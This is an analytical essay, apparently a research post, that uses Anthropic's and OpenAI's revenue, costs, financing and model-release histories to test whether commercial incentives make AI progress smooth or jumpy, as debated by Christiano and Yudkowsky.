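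Several events in those weeks could have made customers spend more. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, at the same prices per token (a small unit of text that the model reads or writes) as the models they replaced, so the extra revenue had to come from extra use. In January it had also launched Claude Cowork, which applies the approach of Claude Code to office work. Anthropic's pricing magnified the effect. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each token. An agent that works for an hour uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question, and NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic itself describes its agents as more compute-intensive. A developer that charged a flat monthly fee would have earned much less from the same change in behaviour.

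Two other explanations, accounting and supply limits, are weaker. Futurum Group says that Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales inflates its headline figures. That raises the level of reported revenue, but it couldn't double the total in seven weeks unless the share of sales through cloud platforms changed enormously. Supply limits would have held revenue down. Along with the April figure, Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new computing capacity, to serve what it called extraordinary demand. If it was short of computing capacity in March, demand rose even faster than revenue.

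### A threshold or a steep curve

A payoff threshold would fit a good part of this story. As in Demirer and colleagues' chains of tasks, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the longest job it can finish at least half the time has about

n = 0.69 ÷ (1 − p)

steps. At 98% reliability per step that is 34 steps, and at 99% it is 69. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the job.

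Suppose a firm has equal numbers of jobs of every length, gives the agent every job it can finish at least half the time, and pays by the step. If the longest job the agent can handle doubles in length, the firm hands over twice as many jobs and their average length doubles, so the bill quadruples. Anthropic's run rate rose 2.1 times between February and April. For the firm's bill to rise by the same factor, the agent's reliability per step would only have to improve from 98% to about 98.6%.

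The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest gain in reliability can produce a surge without any threshold in the model. The bill rises steeply and smoothly with reliability until the firm runs out of long jobs. Claude Code's sales don't fit a true threshold, where customers would buy almost nothing just below some level of reliability and a great deal just above it. You and Bye put the threshold at the release of Opus 4.5, but Claude Code was already earning $1 billion a year in November 2025, before that release.

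The timing still gives the threshold view some support. If Claude Code's run rate more than doubled between New Year and 12 February, it can't have been much above $1.25 billion at New Year. It therefore grew by about a quarter in the last weeks of 2025 and by more than 100% in the next six weeks. Programmers may have discovered over the holidays what the new model could do, or firms may have waited for new budgets in January.

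AI Impacts measures discontinuities by how many years of progress at the previous rate they represent. The same method can be applied to Anthropic's run rate, which grew ninefold in 2025. At that pace, going from $14 billion to $30 billion takes a little over four months. It took less than two, which put the company about two and a half months ahead of its own trend. The lead grew to about four months by late May, but had shrunk to two months by 31 October, when the run rate had grown ninefold since New Year. So despite one of the steepest rises in the history of software sales, the year's growth was close to an extrapolation of 2025's, although that trend was itself many times faster than the one Christiano had predicted.

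OpenAI had comparable models, but its run rate rose by only about a third in the first quarter. It should have surged in the same weeks as Anthropic's if the technology as a whole had crossed a threshold. Much of Anthropic's gain must therefore have come from having the product that programmers preferred at that moment, a lead that can disappear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slow third quarter mostly to the quality of its models relative to competitors'. He writes that people disliked three successive Opus models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the October figure is consistent with that so far.

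Growth resumed after Anthropic had made its product cheaper to use. Rijo reports that, according to the filing, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that switched would have needed to run about 1.7 times as many tasks to keep its bill the same. Anthropic's run rate still rose by $10 billion in October. Large customers also make revenue growth less even. Financial Express reports that five of them provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, so a single firm's decision to change tools could noticeably affect the total.

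The time income takes to double is a partial answer to Yudkowsky's question about how to measure jumpiness. Anthropic's doubling time varied between seven weeks and sixteen months within a single year, which is certainly jumpy. The combined income of Anthropic and OpenAI doubled about every six months in 2024 and 2025, and about every four months in 2026. Yudkowsky would have won a bet on Anthropic's income alone, while Christiano would probably have won a bet on the two companies' combined income, provided that the terms didn't specify a growth rate.

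### Where Christiano expected the profits to come from

In the comments on the conversation, Christiano made the broader claim that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had earned almost as much in recent years. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be especially surprised if AI companions or machine translation jumped into new uses, but wondered whether the jump would show up in profits. He noted that Google already offered translation without making much measurable money from it, and that Christiano might still say Google must expect to earn back what it spends.

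The claim is hard to test literally on coding because there was hardly any profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah. If revenue is used instead of profit, the answer depends on what "almost as much" means. People already paid for AI coding tools in 2022, three years before the boom, so the money did come from an area that an observer could have identified. But Claude Code went from nothing to $1 billion a year within months of its general release, and Cursor grew tenfold in 2025, so one year's revenue in this area was a poor guide to the next year's.

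Christiano offered one numerical version of smoothness, for translation. He guessed that the value of translation would grow more like twofold a year than tenfold, with most of the total growth, on a logarithmic scale, coming in years when it less than tripled. Copilot's subscriber numbers would pass that test, but Anthropic's revenue fails it in every period. It grew about 9 times in 2024 and 12 times in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

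A related remark he made in the same exchange holds up better. He said it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then generate $100 billion a year in revenue. Daily Sabah's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $16 billion on its operations in 2024 and 2025 combined, and another $17 billion in the first half of 2026. By the end of October, its annual revenue run rate was $81 billion, or about $2.50 for each dollar of that spending, compared with $100 in his example.

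## Whether sales or investors pay for the next model

Customers paid for a little over a third of what Anthropic spent in 2025, and investors covered the rest. The third link of the smoothing argument is that sales, or the expectation of sales, pay for the next advance, so losses this large need explaining. Dario Amodei says that sales of each model cover its cost, and that the company loses money only because it is already building a much more expensive successor.

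Amodei gave figures for this in 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He called the example cartoonish, so it illustrates the claim without supporting it.

| Year | Spending on a new model | Revenue from last year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | 0 | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |

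"If every model was a company", Amodei said, the models in the example would be profitable, because each earns twice what it cost to train. He expects that either models will reach the largest size anyone can build, spending will level off and the business will become very profitable, or models will stop improving and the developer will take a single large loss on the last one. Collison suggested that models pay for themselves in nine to twelve months, but Amodei declined to make any specific claim.

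The example leaves out the cost of running the model for customers. If that cost takes more than half of revenue, a model with revenue of twice its training cost loses money. At a gross margin of 30%, a model breaks even when its revenue reaches 3.3 times its training cost. Amodei included running costs in a second example, which he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In that example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, leaving a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion on the next model.

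Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that customers must value each new model enough to keep the return at two to one while costs rise tenfold. Rivals that give their models away must also fail to catch up within a few months. Amodei expects such returns because he thinks a pharmaceutical company will often pay about ten times as much for a model that works like a clever doctoral student as for one that works like a clever undergraduate. He offered no sales data for this.

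Dwarkesh Patel objected that a laboratory that stopped training new models would keep its margins for perhaps two months, until it no longer had the best one. Some of the next model's cost is therefore a cost of staying in business, which a single model's accounts leave out. Amodei replied that spending on new models will eventually level off, and that competition among three or four sellers does not eliminate their profits. He had in mind Cournot's model of competition, in which each firm chooses how much to sell given what the others sell. In the textbook case of identical firms and a straight demand line, three sellers together earn 75% of a monopolist's profit, so each has a quarter of that profit from which to pay for its own model.

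### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues, working with the newsletter Exponential View, tested Amodei's claim on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted all of the company's revenue while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI's monthly revenue first reached $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. An average of nearly $1.5 billion a month over a little more than four months gives about $6 billion.

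The estimate of what it cost to run the models starts from a report that OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 33%. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies the company spent $8.8 billion on computing for customers. The share for GPT-5's months, in proportion to revenue, is $4.1 billion, and servers and networking add $0.2 billion. That leaves a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, a margin of about 30%. Free users account for 40% to 50% of the computing.

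The method divides the year's computing bill in proportion to revenue, so GPT-5's margin had to come out close to the margin for the whole year. It can't show whether GPT-5 was cheaper or more expensive to run than earlier models, but it does test whether OpenAI's sales in those months could repay the research that came before them.

Sevilla and colleagues also subtracted about $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing and $0.2 billion for legal and office costs. That left OpenAI roughly breaking even before it paid Microsoft a reported 20% of revenue. For the staff cost, they assumed that 40% of pay went to running models, because 40% of computing did. To test how much such guesses affect the result, they drew each uncertain cost many times from a plausible range.

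| Margin | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | 30% | 25% to 45% |
| After staff, marketing and office costs, before research and Microsoft's share | −5% | −30% to 10% |

Research was the largest cost. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on it in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing, $4.6 billion on staff and about $1 billion on data, with the rest going to offices and other equipment. They assigned 35% of the year's research spending, or about $5 billion, to the period between 16 April, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, and the day GPT-5 went on sale. That is two and a half times the gross profit.

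The 35% looks too high. Sevilla and colleagues assume that research spending grew 2.3-fold a year, and two thirds of the window falls in the first half of 2025, when spending was lower. At that growth rate, the window contains about 29% of the year's spending, or $4.3 billion. GPT-5 still falls well short of repaying that amount.

They admit that research costs can't be neatly assigned to one model. Work on earlier reasoning models such as o1 helped to produce GPT-5, and failed experiments presumably did too. Counting that work would raise GPT-5's cost, but some of what OpenAI learned while building it will go into GPT-6, which would lower the cost. Their conclusion holds despite much of this uncertainty, because GPT-5 was profitable only if it cost less than $2 billion to develop, and OpenAI spent that much on research every six or seven weeks in mid-2025.

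They also checked whether a longer life would help, by adding the first three months of GPT-5.2. That brought gross profit to about $4 billion, but they thought the extra research raised total cost above $7 billion. At the $700 million a month OpenAI was making by February, closing the gap would take at least another four months.

GPT-5 is a single case, and Sevilla and colleagues say only that other models are plausibly similar. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

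### What a short life does to the accounts

GPT-5 lasted four months, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three. How long GPT-5 needed to repay its $5 billion in research costs from revenue of $1.5 billion a month depends on its gross margin.

| Gross margin | Months needed to repay $5 billion |
|---|---|
| 30% | 11 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 70% | 5 |

Even with an ordinary software company's margin, GPT-5 would have needed about another month of sales to earn back its cost. Falling prices already push developers to release often, and every release by a rival shortens the time a model has to do so.

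Keeping a model on sale for only a short time is a problem because it limits how much the developer benefits from growth. The developer pays for a model before selling it, and in a fast-growing company, sales in a later period are larger than costs in an earlier one. The longer the model stays on sale, the more this helps. Research costs alone don't explain the problem, since a developer that replaces its models twice as often also spends about half as much on research for each one.

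In Amodei's first example, revenue in any year is a fifth of what the company spends on training that year. Each model still earns twice its cost, because the company trained it the year before for a tenth as much. Suppose the company's finances stay the same but it replaces its models every four months. Training costs then rise 2.15-fold from one model to the next, and each model earns only 0.2 × 2.15 = 0.43 of what it cost. Every model is now unprofitable even though the company needs no more outside money than before, so whether each model is profitable can depend on how long models last.

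A better guide to that need is the share of the next model's development cost that the current model's gross profit can cover. To calculate it, divide the current model's gross profit by its development cost, then divide the result by the factor by which development costs rise from one model to the next.

| Case | Gross profit per dollar of development cost | Next model's cost relative to this one | Share of the next model that sales can pay for |
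|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 (ignoring the cost of running the model) | $2.00 | 10 times | 20% |
| Amodei, February 2026 | $3.00 | 10 times | 30% |
| GPT-5 | $0.40 | 1.3 times | about 30% |

The last row applies the 2.3-fold yearly growth rate in research spending to a four-month period. Customers pay for at most a third of the next model in all three cases, even though Amodei's models are very profitable and GPT-5 is not.

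### Who paid in 2026

Anthropic's prospectus contains accounts that can replace these examples. Financial Express lists revenue and operating losses by period, and adding the two gives total operating costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share covered by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.37 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | 36% |
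| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $16.98 billion | 96% |

The costs include research, so the last column shows directly whether sales pay for the next model. Until 2025 they mostly didn't. Anthropic made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It must therefore have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, when sales covered roughly three quarters of its costs, compared with about 110% in the second.

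About $72 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in Nolan's headline is an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes become more valuable when Anthropic's value rises, and the company has to record the increase as a loss, although it pays out no cash.

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. It took 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the company's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year. That is about 59% of the quarter's revenue, so the ratio has stopped falling. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

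Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It had therefore spent only about $10 billion of investors' money, on net, by mid-2026, compared with $21 billion of revenue since 2023. He also reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, though adjusted figures leave out some costs.

OpenAI depends on investors much more than Anthropic does. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which became public through press reports. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, so customers covered 38% of costs, nearly the same share as at Anthropic that year. Only estimates are available for 2026. Sevilla and colleagues' figures imply that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025, and threefold growth would take that to about $51 billion in 2026. OpenAI was earning about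 $40 billion a year in the third quarter, so computing alone probably costs more than customers pay.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, was more optimistic in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel (no relation). He said both companies were moving from funding losses with venture capital to funding growth with their own revenue, and that OpenAI might turn a profit in the third quarter. PYMNTS later reported that OpenAI's losses had mounted. Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic explain why the change could come so quickly. A megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At that peak, its gross margin was 70% to 80%, more than twice OpenAI's in 2025.

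### Research and customers share the same computers

Disappointing sales can speed up a developer's progress over a single year, although we would expect slower progress from the third link. Laboratories reserve computing long before they know how much customers will use, and they can use the remainder for research.

Amodei described this to Dwarkesh Patel with another set of invented figures. A laboratory buys $100 billion of computing for the year. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. The other rows below also assume three dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing used to serve customers.

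| Revenue | Computing used by customers | Computing left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

A laboratory that sells less than it expected has more computing left for research. Amodei concluded that an AI company mostly makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. By his logic, Anthropic's profit in the second quarter of 2026 would mean that customers used computing the company might otherwise have used for research.

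The advantage of weak sales is small, because returns to research spending diminish. Spending $70 billion on research instead of $50 billion produces a model only 1.4 times as large, and Amodei thinks the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. The advantage is also temporary, because a laboratory that loses money this year will find it harder to reserve computing for next year. So the third link operates with a delay of a year or more, about the combined time that three flagships like GPT-5 stay on sale.

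### What the investors are buying

In 2021 Christiano expected money to flow into AI "largely in hopes of future profit". Hardly anyone would dispute this now, but the smoothing argument depends on whether investors hope to make that profit from next year's product or only from fully general AI.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was then below $9 billion. Outside institutions have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Lenders arranged much of this financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

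A lender owed 8.5% a year earns the same return whether Anthropic builds a fully general system or only keeps selling coding assistants, as long as the monthly payments arrive. The loans are therefore a bet on ordinary sales. They also commit Anthropic to keep selling, since a five-year lease would outlast fifteen successive models if each lasted only as long as GPT-5.

Lenders bear only part of this risk. Broadcom, which benefits when Google's chips sell, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip loans, and Google supports the rent on the data centres. The remaining $4.5 billion of chip loans is unprotected and pays 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. If lenders expected to recover half their money after a default, the difference would compensate them for an extra default risk of about 5.5% a year, or roughly one in four over the lease. Epoch AI notes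 that these lenders are also repaid last, which explains part of the difference.

Suppliers that invest in a laboratory also profit from its orders. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing and resell its models. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which is also a shareholder. If a supplier invests $1 billion and gets back $800 million in orders, on which it makes a 25% profit, it recovers $200 million before the laboratory sells anything. Such an investor can tolerate a long run of unprofitable models, though the suppliers' own money is limited too. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

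Shareholders are the group most likely to be paying for full generality. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That is nearly 170 times its annual operating profit, calculated from October's revenue run rate and the third-quarter margin. Investors are unlikely to pay that much for the current products alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

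But the same investors had valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, and lowered that figure after the company disclosed some of its finances. Investors interested only in a distant payoff would have had little reason to care about one quarter's accounts. AI shares were falling worldwide at the time, so the disclosure may explain only part of the drop.

### Could a developer skip a step?

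If investors will fund a laboratory regardless of its sales, it could in principle stop selling weaker systems and put all its resources into a much stronger one. Withholding a model that already exists makes little financial sense, though. GPT-5 didn't repay its research, but OpenAI had already spent that money by August 2025, and selling the model brought in $2 billion more than the computing cost. A developer saves money only if it never builds the intermediate model.

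Even then, some of the research would be needed anyway. Let D be the cost of developing the intermediate model, s the share of that work which the next model needs in any case, and G the gross profit from selling it. Skipping the model saves (1 − s)D and loses G, so it pays when

(1 − s)D > G

With D at $5 billion and G at $2 billion, as for GPT-5, skipping pays only if s is below 60%. A gross margin of 50% would raise G to $3 billion and lower that threshold to 40%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true value of s. Sevilla and colleagues mention that research on one model informs the next, and that even an unprofitable model attracts customers and helps the company raise money. Both effects make skipping less attractive.

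Anthropic could afford to go without sales, but not for long. Its costs in the third quarter were about $15 billion. At that rate, the $131 billion it held in June would last a little over two years. If costs kept growing fourfold a year, it would last about one year. The Indian Express cites a tally of up to $807 billion in agreements for computing, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Spread evenly, that is about $80 billion a year, nearly all of Anthropic's October run rate.

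A laboratory would also gain only modestly by skipping intermediate products. If half of its computing serves customers, moving that half to research doubles what researchers have. At Anthropic's rate of growth, the laboratory would get the same increase by waiting six months. Amodei thinks it would lose more than it gained by giving up sales, because a laboratory without revenue couldn't raise money or sign contracts for next year's computing. Some laboratories without products have raised money, so he overstates the point, but that doesn't suggest that a company spending tens of billions a year could do the same.

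Outside money could still produce a large jump if it arrived all at once, which is why Christiano conceded that a sudden tenfold leap in research spending would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Dylan Patel puts worldwide capital spending on AI at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and about $2 trillion in 2027. Those figures overstate research spending because they include buildings and chips that also serve customers, and a doubling is far from that tenfold leap. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, Anthropic's computing budget takes about 20 months to grow tenfold and OpenAI's takes about 25. At four months per model, each company would release five or six generations in that time.

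## Whether selling products changes what laboratories build

The last step of the smoothing argument is about research choices as well as money. If profits draw effort into every partial advance, a laboratory with customers should do more to improve what it already sells, and pursue fewer long-term, speculative projects, than a laboratory without customers. Alternatively, researchers may choose what to work on for their own reasons, and commercial pressure may affect only when customers get the results.

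OpenAI is the best company to examine because it has written a great deal about its reasons and has made some revealing decisions. Commercial pressure seems to have strongly influenced its release dates and the size of its models, but to have had much less influence on the ideas behind them.

### How customers and rivals influence research

Customers can comment only on what they have used, so their feedback favours small changes. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought the older model back because, as OpenAI (2026) explained, some paying subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list a new coding model on 5 February 2026 and, five days later, an update that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone.

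Product work such as improving a model's personality probably takes few resources from the largest research projects. In Sequoia Capital's interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, said that more computing reliably makes a model more intelligent, while a good personality takes a lot of human thought. He also said that the people who design personalities are mostly not researchers, though turning their designs into a working model is a hard research problem.

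The amount of computing needed to run a model has a larger effect. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing and uses 50 of them to serve customers with a small model. It then releases a large model that needs ten times as much computing for the same work, and a tenth of its customers' work moves to it. The small model now uses 45 units and the large one uses 50, which leaves 5 for research. Customers may pay enough to cover the extra cost, but the laboratory can't get more computing immediately.

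A laboratory could avoid the high running costs of a large model by training a small model to imitate it, which is called distillation, and selling only the small one. High running costs are therefore a good reason not to sell a large model but a weaker reason not to build it. A laboratory that did this would keep its best system in-house, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of advanced prototypes and crude products than to Christiano's.

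Customers have been taking a growing share of OpenAI's computing. In 2024, most of it went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that by 2025 customers used slightly more than all research combined. Research computing still grew, because the total grew so quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's research computing at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

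Rivals mainly affect timing. Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to become widely available in less than a year, so a company can't keep its advantage for long by selling the same model. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

Competition may also affect what laboratories work on. McGrew expects it to push the price of AI agents down towards the cost of the computing they use. He thinks laboratories train expensive models mainly for a chance at the few applications that will stay profitable, such as ChatGPT and coding. If so, they all have a reason to concentrate on the same few uses.

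### OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing each stronger system "iterative deployment", and it justifies the practice by safety rather than revenue. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. The company wanted to avoid situations with only one chance to get things right. It also said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. In December 2023, the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out rules for handling catastrophic risks, credited iterative deployment with improving the company's safety practices (OpenAI, 2023).

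OpenAI explained its view most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is discontinuous, it argued, developers can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It argued that if progress is continuous, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one.

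Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, disputed this history, arguing that the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the gradual philosophy (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). He was also concerned that the new account favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety*, 2025). Altman gave a slightly different account in *Our principles* (2026), calling the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but saying it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

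Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for three stages: research in isolated test environments, closely monitored use inside the company, and release outside it. Each stage can lengthen the time between finishing a model and selling it.

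The policy is mostly about when to release a system and gives researchers little guidance on which system to build next. Releasing models gradually doesn't make the technology advance gradually. In its 2025 account, OpenAI instead starts from the belief that progress is continuous and concludes that deployment helps safety. If capabilities did jump, the policy would offer little protection.

The Decoder also observed that the gradual view fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Safety policy and profit usually lead to the same decisions, so a long list of releases can't show which was responsible for them. Cases where the two conflict are more informative, and OpenAI did hold back models on safety grounds in 2026.

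### GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI soon withdrew

GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computing as GPT-4 in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt to build the model that OpenAI would have called GPT-5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow estimated how much test scores should rise with computing by comparing eight models of different sizes that Meta released in 2024. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as that trend predicted, or better, so it doesn't seem to have been a technical failure.

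GPT-4.5 was very expensive to use, though. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, gives its price as $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, which is 15 times and 10 times GPT-4o's launch prices of $5 and $15. A coding job that read 200,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 would have cost $16.50 with GPT-4.5 and $1.15 with GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a version dated 27 February 2025. On 14 April, 46 days later, OpenAI told developers that it would end their access on 14 July and recommended the smaller GPT-4.1 instead, according to a notice in the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* notes that developers had only had a preview, and that ChatGPT users could still choose the model. ChatGPT users lost it when GPT-5 came out in August.

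Running costs explain the withdrawal fairly well. OpenAI had warned at launch that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers, because it had to balance serving existing models against building new ones. Engadget's *OpenAI is phasing out GPT-4.5 for developers* (2025) says the lower cost of running GPT-4.1 was important to the decision. A user in the same forum thread paraphrased Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, as saying that the company needed the chips back. An analyst quoted by TechTarget also suspected a shortage of computing power, and thought OpenAI was favouring services that earned money directly.

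It is less clear whether running costs also led OpenAI to make GPT-5 smaller. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less computing than GPT-4.5's, the first such drop in the GPT series. It attributes this mainly to new methods for post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. The new methods made tripling post-training computing at least as useful as tripling pre-training computing, and allowed about a tenfold cut in pre-training with no loss of performance. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's illustrative figures, and the third applies its rule about tripling.

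| Design | Pre-training | Post-training | Total | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | GPT-4.5's level |
| Small model, new methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | about the same |
| Small model, new methods, post-training tripled | $20 million | $6 million | $26 million | better |

A laboratory with no customers would also have found post-training cheaper to scale up than pre-training. For the large model, tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost about $4 million. So the cheapest advance in 2025 happened to come in small models, which were also the ones customers could afford.

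But OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and taken a bigger step. Epoch AI believes OpenAI chose not to because experiments on large models take more time and computing, good training data was scarce, and it faced pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding than OpenAI's. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs affected GPT-5's size, since OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a smaller one.

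Commercial pressure seems to have limited the size of GPT-5 by imposing a deadline. OpenAI needed a better model by the summer and could only finish a small one in time. The smaller training run did not mean a smaller advance, because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, and the experiments behind it probably used more computing in total.

Hardware limits also encourage small steps. McGrew explains that a large pre-training run occupies a whole data centre for months and that the next one has to wait years for a bigger data centre, whereas researchers could improve reasoning within six months. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* likewise says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In the release model, this means the interval between releases shortened because the cost of a release fell, which had little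 to do with customers.

Developers can't keep improving models through post-training with little computing. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can increase post-training computing tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pre-training computing, it would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it again would require as much computing as a large pre-training run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training computing than GPT-4.5 had.

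### Where the reasoning models came from

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, and they raised test scores sharply. If customers had asked for them, there would be a strong case that selling products changes what laboratories build.

McGrew says that in 2020, when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3, it was already starting to experiment with letting models use more computing while they answer, and that it really began developing the idea of reasoning in 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so its users can't have prompted the work. McGrew describes reasoning as a "missing piece". Early language models had to answer instantly, whereas a person needs time with pencil and paper to multiply two five-digit numbers. People rarely write down their thoughts in full, so the models could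 not learn to reason just by copying published text and had to work out useful chains of thought for themselves.

He does not mention customer demand. He also recalls that much of the plan was obvious inside OpenAI in 2020, including larger models, image handling and eventually a model that could operate a computer. If he is right, products helped pay over the next five years for a plan that researchers had made before OpenAI had many customers. But one former manager's recollection is limited evidence, and a plan looks more obvious after it has worked. Customers may also have influenced how much OpenAI spent on reasoning once that work began to succeed.

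The effect of commerce is easier to see in the timing of releases. When OpenAI trained o1, its researchers already wanted the model to use tools, such as web search, while it reasoned. This proved difficult, and customers did not get this feature until o3 was released in April 2025. OpenAI could have kept its reasoning models to itself until then and released one much larger improvement. Instead it sold o1 without tools, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had their own reasoning models within months.

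A three-year research programme produced an important advance, which then reached the market in stages. Christiano would expect the gradual release. Yudkowsky could point out that, during those three years, customers could not have learned from any product that the idea was coming.

### Researchers who say products came first

Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to keep AI far more capable than people under control. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) recounts that he resigned in May 2024, hours after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, announced his departure. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

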